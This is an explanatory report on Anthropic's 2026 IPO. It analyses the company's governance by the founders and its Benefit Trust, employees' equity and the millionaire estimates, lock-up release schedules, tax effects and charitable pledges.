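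- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner. Neither the founders nor the shareholders choose them, though the trustees must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone.

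The Trust's power is indirect. Anthropic states in the S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trustees thought the company was taking reckless risks, they could replace directors, and the new board could then change the company's plans or management. That could work for a slow dispute about direction, but it is a clumsy way to stop the release of one dangerous model.

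The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. A director it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei had the deciding vote for at least four months on a board that the Trust was supposed to control.

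Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees join them, which implies that the founders can't do so alone. Employees other than the founders received a special stock, Class E, for this kind of decision, and it carries votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz's summary doesn't include the majority required, so it is hard to judge how often such an override could succeed.

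Before the IPO, loops had found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and guessed that the Trust's agreement, which was not public, let a large majority dissolve the Trust. The employees' role is therefore one of the S-1's more important disclosures, because the founders might be able to overrule the Trust by persuading their staff, even though outside investors can't get rid of it by buying shares.

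### Would the founders give up billions to slow down?

Anthropic warns in the S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so the company might one day have to choose between delaying a dangerous system and keeping up with its rivals. If a delay halved the 4 December share price, each founder would lose about $15 billion on paper.

Evidence about AI risk is often ambiguous, and people with $15 billion at stake may find the arguments for carrying on more convincing than they otherwise would. This could happen even if the founders aren't greedy, and they may not notice it.

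Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 gives critics some support. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic won't on its own carry out most of "Pacing the Frontier", a set of industry-wide proposals. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it thinks the other measures are useful only if its competitors adopt them too.

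None of this shows that the founders' wealth caused the change in tone. An S-1 is meant to sell shares, so a company with no rich founders would also have reasons to sound reassuring in one. Anthropic says it is pressing ahead because of competition. According to Mowshowitz, its core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. In practice, this motive is hard to separate from the financial one, because losing to OpenAI would also cost the founders most of their money.

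The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock weaken the argument from greed. If they keep those pledges, which aren't legally binding, each would have about $6 billion left at the 4 December price, or $3 billion if the price halved. That loss would hardly change how any of them lives, and each has already received $280 million in cash.

But the pledges also give the founders a different reason to keep growing the company. Of the $15 billion that each founder would lose, $12 billion was pledged to charity. A founder who thinks that $12 billion could save many lives may be more reluctant to give it up than a personal fortune. The pledges help only if the founder thinks the risk from AI is worse than the loss of those donations.

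The company's charitable plans also give even the people at Anthropic who care most about doing good a reason to want a high share price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lets the board add 2% of the company's shares to the Public Benefit Fund, on top of the initial 5%, each time the company's value rises by another 50% above a set baseline. A higher valuation therefore makes the fund's shares worth more and can also increase their number.

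Founder control addresses concerns about shareholders better than concerns about the founders themselves. Reuters described Founder LLC as insulating Anthropic's leaders from market forces, and the documents support this. If four founders wanted to delay a profitable model, outside shareholders couldn't vote them down or replace any directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people it affects. A board that gave up profit for safety would therefore have a good legal defence.

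These arrangements make a slowdown possible but don't require one. If the founders themselves were reluctant to slow down, their voting rights would protect them from shareholders who wanted more caution. Popular AI similarly argues that the structure could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns but also concentrates safety decisions in a small group.

This makes the Trust the most important safeguard, since its trustees are the only people in the structure who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Its main weakness is that the people who can overrule it would lose the most from a lower share price. The founders have about $200 billion at stake, and staff options and other awards cover about 2.9 billion shares. Employees who joined partly for Anthropic's mission might still side with the trustees, but nobody knows how they would vote with that much money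 involved.

Mowshowitz also doubts the Trust because it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support his view. Anthropic names AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in the Trust, but none of the four trustees serving at the IPO built their career in that field. Bernanke and Fontaine have made high-stakes decisions, which would help in a crisis, but they would have to rely on others to tell them that a model was dangerous.

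Anthropic's computing contracts may limit the founders more than their wealth does. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September, whether or not it slows down. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion before the IPO, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. Together that is about three and a half times the year's commitments, so the IPO has made a temporary pause easier to afford. A pause of several years would be much harder, because most of the roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due later and Anthropic would need growing revenue to pay it.

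## Employees: how many became millionaires, and how that is estimated

Anthropic had to publish its co-founders' holdings, but it has never said how much stock its other employees own. In June 2026, Fortune wrote that an IPO could make hundreds of employees millionaires. By October, 金融界 was reporting that many of Anthropic's thousands of employees would become millionaires. The most widely repeated estimate after the first day of trading was about 5,100 millionaires, or 96% of the staff.

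The filing allows a fairly reliable estimate of the total value of staff awards. Estimates of how many employees are millionaires are much less reliable because they depend on guesses about how much each employee holds.

### Options, RSUs and vesting

Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed exercise price. At the average exercise price of $2.91, an option was worth $80.09 at the IPO price of $83. An RSU costs the employee nothing, so it was worth $83. If the shares fell to $2, the option would be worthless but the RSU would be worth $2.

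US tax rules effectively require a private company to set the exercise price at its common stock's value on the grant date. According to Augment, a firm that trades shares in private companies, independent appraisers estimate this value from the latest funding round, similar public companies and cash flow forecasts. They repeat the appraisal at least once a year and usually ignore anonymous trades between private holders.

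The appraised price is often well below what investors pay for preferred stock. Anthropic granted its finance chief, Krishna Rao, 14 million options at $1.30 each in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026). That year, buyers of the Anthropic preferred shares that FTX held paid about $3.00 each.

Employees earn their awards gradually, a process called vesting. A common schedule at US start-ups spreads an award over four years, and nothing vests in the first year. Anyone who leaves keeps the vested part and normally loses the rest.

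### Why early staff hold so much more

Very few people worked at Anthropic when its shares were cheap. The company grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*) and had fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024 (Firoz, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*). It had 2,500 by early 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei spends up to 40% of his time*) and about 5,300 by 30 September. More than half of the staff therefore joined in 2026, at share prices of roughly $26 or more.

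In a hypothetical comparison, one employee joined in autumn 2022 and received 1 million options at $0.52, which 凤凰网 gives as the average exercise price of options outstanding at the end of 2023. The other joined in June 2026 and received 17,000 RSUs.

| Share price | Early employee, 1 million options | 2026 hire, 17,000 RSUs |
|---|---|---|
| $58.90, Series H | $58.4 million | $1.00 million |
| $83, IPO price | $82.5 million | $1.41 million |
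| $97.17, first day's close | $96.7 million | $1.65 million |
| About $126, 4 December | $125.5 million | $2.14 million |

When granted, the early employee's options covered $520,000 of stock, about half as much as the newcomer's RSUs, but they are now worth 58 times as much. On a four-year vesting schedule, the early employee had earned the whole award by the IPO, while the newcomer will receive no shares until June 2027.

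Andrew Benson, founder of the private-share tracking company Hill, told CNN that joining early matters more financially than being senior. He expects people who joined in 2023 or 2024 to do better than many senior staff who joined this year. These early employees could include people in modest jobs. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 advertisement for an administrative post managing executives' diaries and processing expenses. The advertisement offered $140,000 to $190,000 a year and described equity as an important part of the pay.

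Rao was a senior and fairly early employee. His 14 million options were worth $1.14 billion at the IPO price and about $1.75 billion on 4 December, before tax and assuming he stays long enough to earn them all.

### What all the awards are worth

At the IPO price, the 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other awards (presumably mostly RSUs) in Anthropic's amended filing were worth:

- options: 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) = $144 billion
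- other awards: 1.1 billion × $83 = $91 billion
- total: about $235 billion

The press figure was $232 billion, and the $3 billion difference could come from rounding in the number of options. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, divides the $232 billion by 5,300 employees to get roughly $44 million each. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives the same figure but attributes it to other reports, so the article adds little confirmation.

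| Share price | Options | Other awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90, Series H | $101 billion | $65 billion | $166 billion |
| $83, IPO price | $144 billion | $91 billion | $235 billion |
| $97.17, first day's close | $170 billion | $107 billion | $277 billion |
| About $126, 4 December | $222 billion | $139 billion | $360 billion |

Anthropic put the paper gain on staff options at $119 billion at the end of September, according to 凤凰网. Across 1.8 billion options, that gain implies a share price of about $69, which is between the Series H price and the IPO price, so the company's figure is consistent with this calculation.

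The total probably includes the co-founders' options and RSUs, but these make up less than 2% of the 2.9 billion awards. It excludes the shares the founders already own and any that other staff got by exercising options earlier, so employees other than the founders may own considerably more than $235 billion of stock at the IPO price.

Some larger published figures also include the founders' shares. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) puts the wealth of the staff and co-founders at $433 billion at the first day's closing price. The founders' 1,686 million shares made up $164 billion of that, leaving about $269 billion for the rest of the staff, close to the total in the table.

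The article's headline says that staff gained $430 billion "overnight". More than a third of that belongs to seven people, and the full $430 billion stake was already worth about $265 billion at the Series H price in May. The article says that the total dropped to about $350 billion when the shares fell to $88, but at that price it should have been nearer $400 billion.

### Why the average misleads

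The $44 million average divides the value of awards to current and former staff, including awards not yet earned, by the number of current staff. Investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That fits Anthropic's headcount, which was about half its present size nine months before the IPO. If Anthropic makes new hires wait a year for their first shares, more than half of its employees had not yet earned any of their initial award when trading began.

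The distribution matters even more. Hill's estimates, which CNN published and Firoz repeats, are:

- about 5,100 employees with more than $1 million
- about 2,800 with more than $10 million
- about 600 with more than $100 million

If 2,800 of 5,300 employees have more than $10 million, the median employee has a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The other 2,500 have at most $10 million each, or $25 billion together, which is about 11% of the $232 billion. On Hill's figures, slightly more than half of the staff, plus former employees, therefore hold at least 89% of the awards.

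### How much to trust the millionaire counts

Hill's figures come from a model. Reuters puts the number of non-founder employees with at least $100 million at 598. This looks like a count of real people, but it is an estimate that Reuters could not verify, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it divides its awards. Fore cites CNBC's figure of at least 400 early hires.

Hill used the $83 IPO price, but how it divided the awards among employees is less clear. A model like this would normally combine hiring dates with assumptions about typical grants for each job and year. If the assumed grants for recent hires are too large, the estimated number of millionaires will be too high even if the total for all employees is right.

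One way to test the estimates is to work out how large a grant an employee needed to become a millionaire. The table uses the share price in each funding round and treats the whole award as RSUs.

| Joined around | Share price then | Grant needed for $1 million at the IPO price | Grant needed for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $68,000 | $680,000 |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $170,000 | $1.7 million |
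| February 2026 | $25.91 | $310,000 | $3.1 million |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $710,000 | $7.1 million |

The figure of 600 people with more than $100 million each is plausible. Each would need about 1.2 million shares, and together they would need about 720 million, a quarter of all staff awards. Anthropic had nearly 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so there were enough early staff to account for 600 people.

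The figure of 2,800 employees above $10 million is harder to believe. Anthropic had 2,500 employees in early 2026, so the group would have to include nearly everyone who had joined by then and a few hundred later hires. Someone who joined in September 2025 would have needed a grant of about $1.7 million to pass $10 million. Anthropic may well have granted that much to researchers and engineers, but probably not to most of its administrative staff.

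The claim that 96% are millionaires also depends on recent hires. Someone who joined after the Series H needed a grant of at least $710,000 to be a millionaire, or about $180,000 a year over four years. That would roughly double the pay of an assistant on the salary in the 2024 advertisement. The claim has become more plausible since the IPO, because at the 4 December price a grant of about $470,000 was enough.

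A second model, by the research firm Sacra, covers only vested equity. Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had vested stock worth at least $1 million before tax, at a company valuation of $1.35 trillion, according to 凤凰网. This figure happens to match Hill's estimate of the number of people above $10 million, but the two estimates measure different things.

Sacra's estimate is more useful for judging what employees already have. It suggests at most about half of the current staff had earned $1 million by the IPO. Hill's figure of 5,100 almost certainly includes unvested awards, so many of those people will become millionaires only if they stay and the share price holds.

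Both estimates are far above the June figure of "hundreds". The higher IPO price explains only part of the gap, since a stake worth $1 million at $83 a share was already worth $710,000 at the price investors had just paid. By Hill's estimate, Anthropic also created more millionaires than SpaceX, whose IPO produced about 4,400 among 22,000 employees, or one in five.

### Chances to sell before the IPO

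Some employees had already sold shares privately to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic also let staff sell in a tender offer, in which a company arranges for buyers to purchase employees' shares at a set price.

Augment puts the valuation in that offer at $350 billion, the same as the February 2026 Series G valuation before adding that round's $30 billion of new cash. If the tender used the Series G price, employees received $25.91 a share, adjusted for the later split. At that price, someone who sold $1 million of stock gave up shares worth $3.2 million at the IPO price and $4.9 million on 4 December.

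Many employees declined to sell shares at a $350 billion valuation, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic at $350B, Forge at $1T*. Trades between private holders later pushed the implied valuation towards $1 trillion. Vested Finance concludes that employees had effectively rejected the earlier valuation as too low.

That may be right, since employees could see how quickly the business was growing. But people also keep shares to put off a tax bill, or because they expect an IPO soon. And selling some stock was reasonable for anyone whose salary and savings both depended on one young company, even though they would have made more by keeping it.

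### What the money may do to the staff

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would leave. Benson told CNN that few had left before the IPO, because staff understood what their equity could become. This is an outsider's impression of a period when most staff could not easily sell their shares, so it is weak evidence about what they will do now.

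The effect will probably differ between early and recent hires. In the earlier example, the 2026 hire would lose the whole award by resigning, but the 2022 hire could leave and keep shares worth $125 million. Anthropic can offer early staff new awards, though another few million dollars may not influence someone who already has that much. The employees who have worked on Claude the longest therefore have the least financial reason to stay. Two weeks of trading is too short to tell whether they are leaving, especially as most still can't sell the bulk of their shares.

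### The argument about inequality

Fore notes that Hill's 598 employees outnumber the people worth $100 million or more in London, Paris or Los Angeles. Only New York and San Francisco have more, according to Henley & Partners, a firm that advises wealthy people on moving abroad. The comparison is loose because it rests on a model of unsold shares, some probably unvested.

Steve Rattner, an American financier, calculated that the $433 billion held by Anthropic's staff and founders exceeded the combined wealth of the poorest third of Americans. The comparison partly reflects how little that third owns, since $433 billion divided among them would be less than $10,000 per household.

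Hana Ivanhoe of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam America told Fortune that people were getting rich from such IPOs "at the expense of everyone else". We can't conclude that from the IPO alone, because employees' shares rose on investors' expectations of large profits, which could come from useful new services, replacing workers, or both. Her concern about the concentration of wealth is easier to support, since by Hill's figures, even within Anthropic, about a tenth of the staff hold at least a quarter of the awards.

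Dario Amodei shares some of this concern. In January he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that those who gain most from AI should give away wealth and power. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, instead wants changes to the tax code, which would not depend on voluntary giving by the new millionaires.

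## When the gains can be turned into cash

Most of Anthropic's owners and employees could sell little or nothing when trading began. MarketWatch reports that agreements restricting sales cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that could be issued from options, RSUs and convertible notes. Most holders will be free to sell by mid-May 2027, and employees will owe tax on much of what they receive.

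### Who sold in the IPO

In August 2026, Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the IPO, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. It was also considering longer lock-ups than usual. Anthropic later did both, but mainly for its founders.

Under the final prospectus, the company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares offered and the seven co-founders sold 23.65 million, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026). No other existing holder sold shares in the offering. The founders received about $1.95 billion after the banks' fee of roughly 0.7%.

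Venture funds and ordinary employees therefore could not sell at the $83 IPO price. Some employees could instead sell on the market, for more or less than $83 depending on when they sold. The first trade was at $111.50, but the shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). At the 4 December price of about $126, the shares the founders sold would have brought in $1 billion more.

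### How the lock-up works

A lock-up is a private contract that US law doesn't require. Banks insist on it because they have just sold shares to their clients, who would be angry if insiders sold heavily the next morning. Insiders also know more about the business than new buyers do, and making them wait gives the public time to see some results before buying insiders' shares.

Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in stages, whereas the usual lock-up bars everyone from selling for about 180 days and then ends all at once. Some stages have fixed dates and others depend on the company's results, and different groups can sell different percentages of their shares.

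The table combines MarketWatch's figures from the final prospectus with later terms from Canelakes and Novaknown. The running total starts with the 1,127 million shares sold in the IPO.

| Date | Shares released | Value at about $126 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, first trading day | up to 315 million, held by employees and other non-founder insiders | $40 billion | 1.44 billion |
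| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million | $38 billion | 1.75 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million | $38 billion | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | up to 353 million | $44 billion | 2.40 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | up to 353 million | $44 billion | 2.75 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | about 1.7 billion | $214 billion | about 4.5 billion |
| After later results, by about 17 May 2027 for most holders | most of the rest | | |
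| Around 17 May 2027 | 29% of the co-founders' shares, about 480 million | $61 billion | |
| By 18 November 2027, or earlier after third-quarter results | the co-founders' remaining shares | | |

The number of tradable shares could thus grow in 76 days from 1.127 billion (8.4% of the shares outstanding) to about 2.75 billion (about 21%). The later figures are upper limits, since the releases are subject to caps and conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Some of the released shares are also Class N shares, which don't trade on the Nasdaq until they convert.

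Novaknown reports that larger holders can sell only 1.8% of their shares on 15 December, the first of these dates. If that limit applies to Iconiq, the firm could sell about 5 million of its roughly 289 million shares, for around $650 million. Some smaller holders must be able to sell a higher percentage, because 1.8% of all 15.5 billion locked shares would be only 279 million.

Securities law may prevent some investors from selling even after the lock-up ends. Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale* includes model prospectus wording explaining that, under the SEC's Rule 144, holders of privately bought shares can resell more freely once the company has been filing public reports for 90 days. Before then, an outside investor generally needs to have held the shares for a year. Anthropic reaches 90 days in mid-February, so investors who bought in the Series H in May will probably get little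 use from the December and January dates. Iconiq and GIC bought their first shares in September 2025, so those shares already pass the one-year test.

### Why many employees must wait until spring

Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The first-day release of 315 million shares was capped at 10% of what employees and other non-founder insiders hold. They can sell another 35% after the annual results and the remaining 55% later.

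Anthropic hasn't set a date for those results. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a "non-accelerated filer", which means it has 90 days after its financial year ends to file an annual report. The 35% should therefore become available by early April. The remaining 55% follows by about 17 May, or somewhat sooner if first-quarter results come out early enough.

Take the employee from the previous section with 1 million fully vested options at $0.52. If the 10% and 35% apply to each person separately, this employee could sell:

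- 100,000 shares from the first day, worth $12.5 million at the 4 December price
- 350,000 after the annual results, worth $44 million
- 550,000 by mid-May, worth $69 million

The colleague hired in June 2026 will have no shares yet on any of those dates.

The 10% cap also gives a rough idea of who could sell in the spring. If 315 million shares are 10% of the group's holdings, the group holds about 3.15 billion, close to the 2.9 billion staff options and other awards in the filing. Thirty-five percent of 3.15 billion is 1.1 billion, or about two-thirds of the shares due for release after the annual results. Fewer shares will be for sale if the 3.15 billion includes awards that employees haven't earned yet.

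Employees who know unpublished results can't legally trade on them, which is one reason to time a share release for just after an earnings report. Many public companies let staff set up a selling schedule in advance, known as a 10b5-1 plan. The broker then sells on the agreed dates or at the agreed prices, whatever the employee learns in the meantime. Most employees must wait 30 days after signing a plan before the first sale, and directors and top executives must wait at least 90.

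### Will the extra shares push the price down?

Michael Kramer, a fund manager, argues in MarketWatch that prices generally fall when supply increases, and that Anthropic's stock may disappoint because "there was simply too much of it". EconoTimes reports that Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned on Bloomberg Television that the end of insider lock-ups could contribute to a fall in the wider market.

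A lock-up release allows more shareholders to sell, though many of them may not want to. GIC intends to stay invested, Amazon has said it is keeping its stake, and some employees turned down a chance to sell at a much lower price earlier in the year. Unlike a funding round, the release creates no new shares, and it doesn't change Anthropic's profits or each existing share's claim on them.

Buyers also know the dates. If investors were sure the price would drop on 15 December, they would sell earlier, until the price already reflected the expected drop. Only a surprise, such as more holders selling than the market had expected, should move the price much on the day.

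Kramer's argument still has some merit. When few shares are available, the most optimistic buyers can set the price, and people who think it is too high may struggle to borrow shares to bet against it. More supply makes both less likely. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), a study of 1,948 US lock-ups by Laura Field and Gordon Hanka, found that shares fell by about 1.5% more than expected over the three days around expiry. The drop was larger for venture-backed companies. At the 4 December price, 1.5% is about $2 a share.

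Anthropic's own shares have moved far more than that without any release, rising about 70% from their November low to 4 December. Employees could have sold heavily on the first day, but outsiders can't tell whether they did. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, so insiders would have accounted for only 37% of the volume even if they had sold all 315 million. Novaknown found that none of Anthropic's eight directors and officers had reported a sale on the market by 26 November, but most employees don't have to report their sales.

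The evidence from two other AI-related IPOs in 2026 is inconclusive. Shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. But other chip stocks had already been falling for weeks, so it's hard to say how much of the drop came from insiders selling. SpaceX took 21 trading sessions to fall below its IPO price and Anthropic took four, before any of its dated lockup releases, so a small supply of tradable shares evidently didn't protect the price.

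I guess the effect will be modest in December and larger after the annual results, when 1.7 billion shares become available at once and employees have tax bills to pay.

### How employees are taxed

US tax law treats RSUs as wages, so employees owe income tax on the shares' full market value on the day they receive them, even if they sell none. Private companies often make RSUs conditional on an IPO as well as time worked, because otherwise staff would owe tax on shares they couldn't sell. The drawback is that several years' worth of shares can arrive and become taxable on the same day.

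Options give employees more control over when they are taxed, because nothing is taxable until they exercise them. When an employee exercises an ordinary option, the gap between the share price and the exercise price counts as wages.

Many start-ups also grant incentive stock options. An employee who keeps the shares for at least a year after exercise and two years after the grant pays the lower federal rate for long-term investments on the whole gain, which is at most 23.8%, compared with 37% for wages. Each year, only $100,000 of stock, valued at the time of the grant, can become exercisable under these options. The gap between the exercise price and the stock's value at exercise also counts towards the alternative minimum tax, a second federal calculation that can produce a large bill before the employee has sold anything.

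California taxes wages and investment gains at the same rates, up to 13.3%, so waiting to sell saves no state tax. A California employee with a large award pays roughly half of it in federal and state taxes.

Suppose an employee received 10,000 RSU shares on the first day of trading, valued at that day's close of $97.17:

1. The employee has $971,700 of extra wages and, at a combined rate of 50%, owes about $486,000 on them.
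2. The company withholds tax at standard flat rates: 22% federal, 10.23% for California and 2.35% for Medicare. That comes to $336,000, and the company covers it by keeping 3,458 of the shares.
3. The employee has 6,542 shares left and still owes $150,000, due by 15 April 2027.

Most employees will not know about the gap in the third step unless someone warns them, because the company appears to have dealt with the tax already. What the employee ends up with depends on the price when the remaining shares are sold:

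| Sale price | Proceeds from 6,542 shares | Left after the remaining tax |
|---|---|---|
| $126 | $824,000 | about $580,000 |
| $83 | $543,000 | about $393,000 |
| $40 | $262,000 | about $112,000 |
| $20 | $131,000 | about −$19,000 |

The first row includes tax on the further gain since the first day. At $40 a share, the employee would have paid $486,000 in tax on an award worth $400,000. The fall in price produces a capital loss, but the employee can deduct only $3,000 of it a year from wages and can use the rest only to offset other investment gains.

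An employee can avoid most of this risk by selling early. In this example, selling 10% of the award on the first day would have raised up to $97,000 towards the $150,000. The release after the annual results should cover the rest before the April deadline if the price holds up. An employee who keeps every share in the hope of further gains is risking money owed in tax.

### What California has collected

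The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's budget adviser, estimates that the IPO brought California roughly $1 billion in income tax withholding in November (Sisney, 2026, *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*). That is more than half of the $1.8 billion by which withholding exceeded the state's budget projection that month.

The state left this money out of its revised forecast in May, explaining that the timing and value of the Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX offerings were too uncertain (quoted in Sisney, *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates*).

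At the 10.23% withholding rate, $1 billion of tax corresponds to nearly $10 billion of income, the value of about 110 million shares at $90 each, or 4% of all staff options and other awards. So most of the awards had probably not become taxable by the end of November. This is plausible because more than half the staff joined this year and option holders can choose when to exercise.

The $1 billion probably excludes tax on the founders' sales, because employers don't withhold tax on gains from shares people already own. If all seven founders pay California's top rate on nearly the whole amount, the state will collect about $260 million more.

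If California eventually taxed all $235 billion of staff awards at the withholding rate, it would collect about $24 billion over several years. The actual amount could be very different, depending on the share price, how many employees stay long enough to earn their awards, how many live in the state, and how many give shares away.

*California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives other reasons for the state to expect less tax revenue from the year's big IPOs. Some companies' RSUs vest without an IPO, so staff pay tax on them as they vest, and tender offers also bring some of the tax forward. Rich shareholders can borrow against their stock instead of selling it, then leave it to their heirs, who owe no income tax on the earlier gain. This works for founders' shares but not for RSUs, which are taxable when employees receive the shares.

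The $1 billion is half of the $2 billion deficit that California expects next year, but only 0.3% of its annual budget, according to DoNews' *Anthropic IPO为加州带来10亿美元税收*. Withholding on stock pay at some of the state's biggest technology companies already made up about 10% of all its income tax withholding in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California tax revenue getting a boost from AI boom*. State analysts warn that the annual deficit could reach $35 billion by 2028–29 if the AI boom ends abruptly in 2027, according to Yu's *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026).

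## How much has been promised to charity

Anthropic, its co-founders and its employees have promised about 3 billion shares, roughly a sixth of the company, to charitable causes. The shares were worth $249 billion at the IPO price and $377 billion on 4 December. The co-founders can still withdraw nearly half of what was promised, and only a small part is known to have reached charities so far.

### The co-founders' 80%

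Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their own Anthropic stock. Anthropic dates the pledges to its founding, in an announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The share counts in the S-1 give their value:

- shares held by the seven: 1,686 million
- 80% of those: 1,348 million
- value at the $83 IPO price: $112 billion, or $16 billion per founder
- value at about $126, the 4 December price: $170 billion

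The $112 billion matches the figure Pollard reported. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, did the same calculation in October with the Series H price.

In the S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes. They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. The S-1 also leaves Benjamin Mann out of the pledges because it doesn't count him as a co-founder.

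Lichtenberg reports that Dario Amodei has moved 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds, the only transfer on record. They were worth about $380 million at the IPO price, or 2.3% of what he has pledged. Other founders may also have donated shares that don't appear in the ownership table, which would include donated shares only if the founder still voted them.

Sataua lists private foundations among the vehicles the founders could use. A founder who put $16 billion of stock into a family foundation would fulfill the pledge immediately. But US law requires such a foundation to spend only about 5% of its assets a year, so working charities might receive $800 million in the first year and wait decades for the rest.

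### The employee match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each share pledged by newer staff. In 2022 Anthropic's job advertisements offered the 3-for-1 match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. People who joined from 2025 reportedly get the 1-for-1 match on up to a quarter of their grant.

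On those terms, an employee who joined in 2022 and received 1 million shares could pledge 500,000 of them. With the match, charities would get 2 million shares, worth $166 million at the IPO price. A 2026 hire with 17,000 RSUs could pledge 4,250, and charities would get 8,500 shares with the match, worth about $706,000.

A gift becomes irreversible when the shares reach a charity or a donor-advised fund. Until then it is a promise, and US states differ on when a charity can enforce one. The company's match gives early staff an extra reason to follow through, because if an employee keeps $1 million of pledged stock, charities also lose the $3 million the company would have given.

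According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock at $95 a share and that the company would add about $53 billion, an average match of 2.3 to 1. These totals would result if $15 billion of the pledges were matched 3-for-1 and $8 billion were matched 1-for-1, so longer-serving staff probably account for about two-thirds of the pledged stock.

The $23 billion represents about 242 million shares, or 8% of all staff options and other awards. If the half of the staff who take part hold half of the awards, they have pledged about a sixth of their stock on average, well below the maximum early employees could pledge. The estimate may leave out shares that staff have already donated.

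### The Public Benefit Fund

The largest promise by the company itself is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it announced on 18 October, eight days before the S-1 became public. Anthropic put 846.8 million new shares into the fund, equal to 5% of its fully diluted shares in June. It had said stockholders would need to approve this. Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the S-1, where Anthropic reports the contribution as already made.

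The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a non-profit so that the fund could switch between kinds of giving, including large donations to charities and direct payments to groups of people. The company named workers who lose out because of AI as one possible group.

Anthropic still controls these shares. Its board decides what the fund pays out until the directors approve a separate governance structure. The fund can donate its shares or sell them. The company has promised more details in the coming months but hasn't announced a date for any payments. At the IPO price, a private foundation of the same size would have to spend about $3.5 billion a year.

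The board can also add up to 2% of the company's shares each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the IPO price.

| Milestone | Share price | Approximate value of the company | Total contributed to the fund, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 5% |
| First | $124.50 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| Second | $186.75 | $3.4 trillion | 9% |
| Third | $280.13 | $5.2 trillion | 11% |

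The shares closed above the first milestone on 4 December, but the closing price must be above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the ten-day average must be above it just before the board issues the shares. The board could therefore act in about the middle of April 2027 at the earliest. A full 2% would be about 370 million shares, worth $46 billion at $124.50 each. Even if the price stays high, the directors can decide to add nothing.

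### What the gifts cost other shareholders

Pollard reports that Anthropic makes its match in new Class N shares, so both the match and the fund dilute the company's other shareholders. Together they come to about 1.4 billion shares, almost exactly as many as Anthropic sold in the IPO and the private sale to technology companies. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from those sales, but it gets no money for the shares it gives away.

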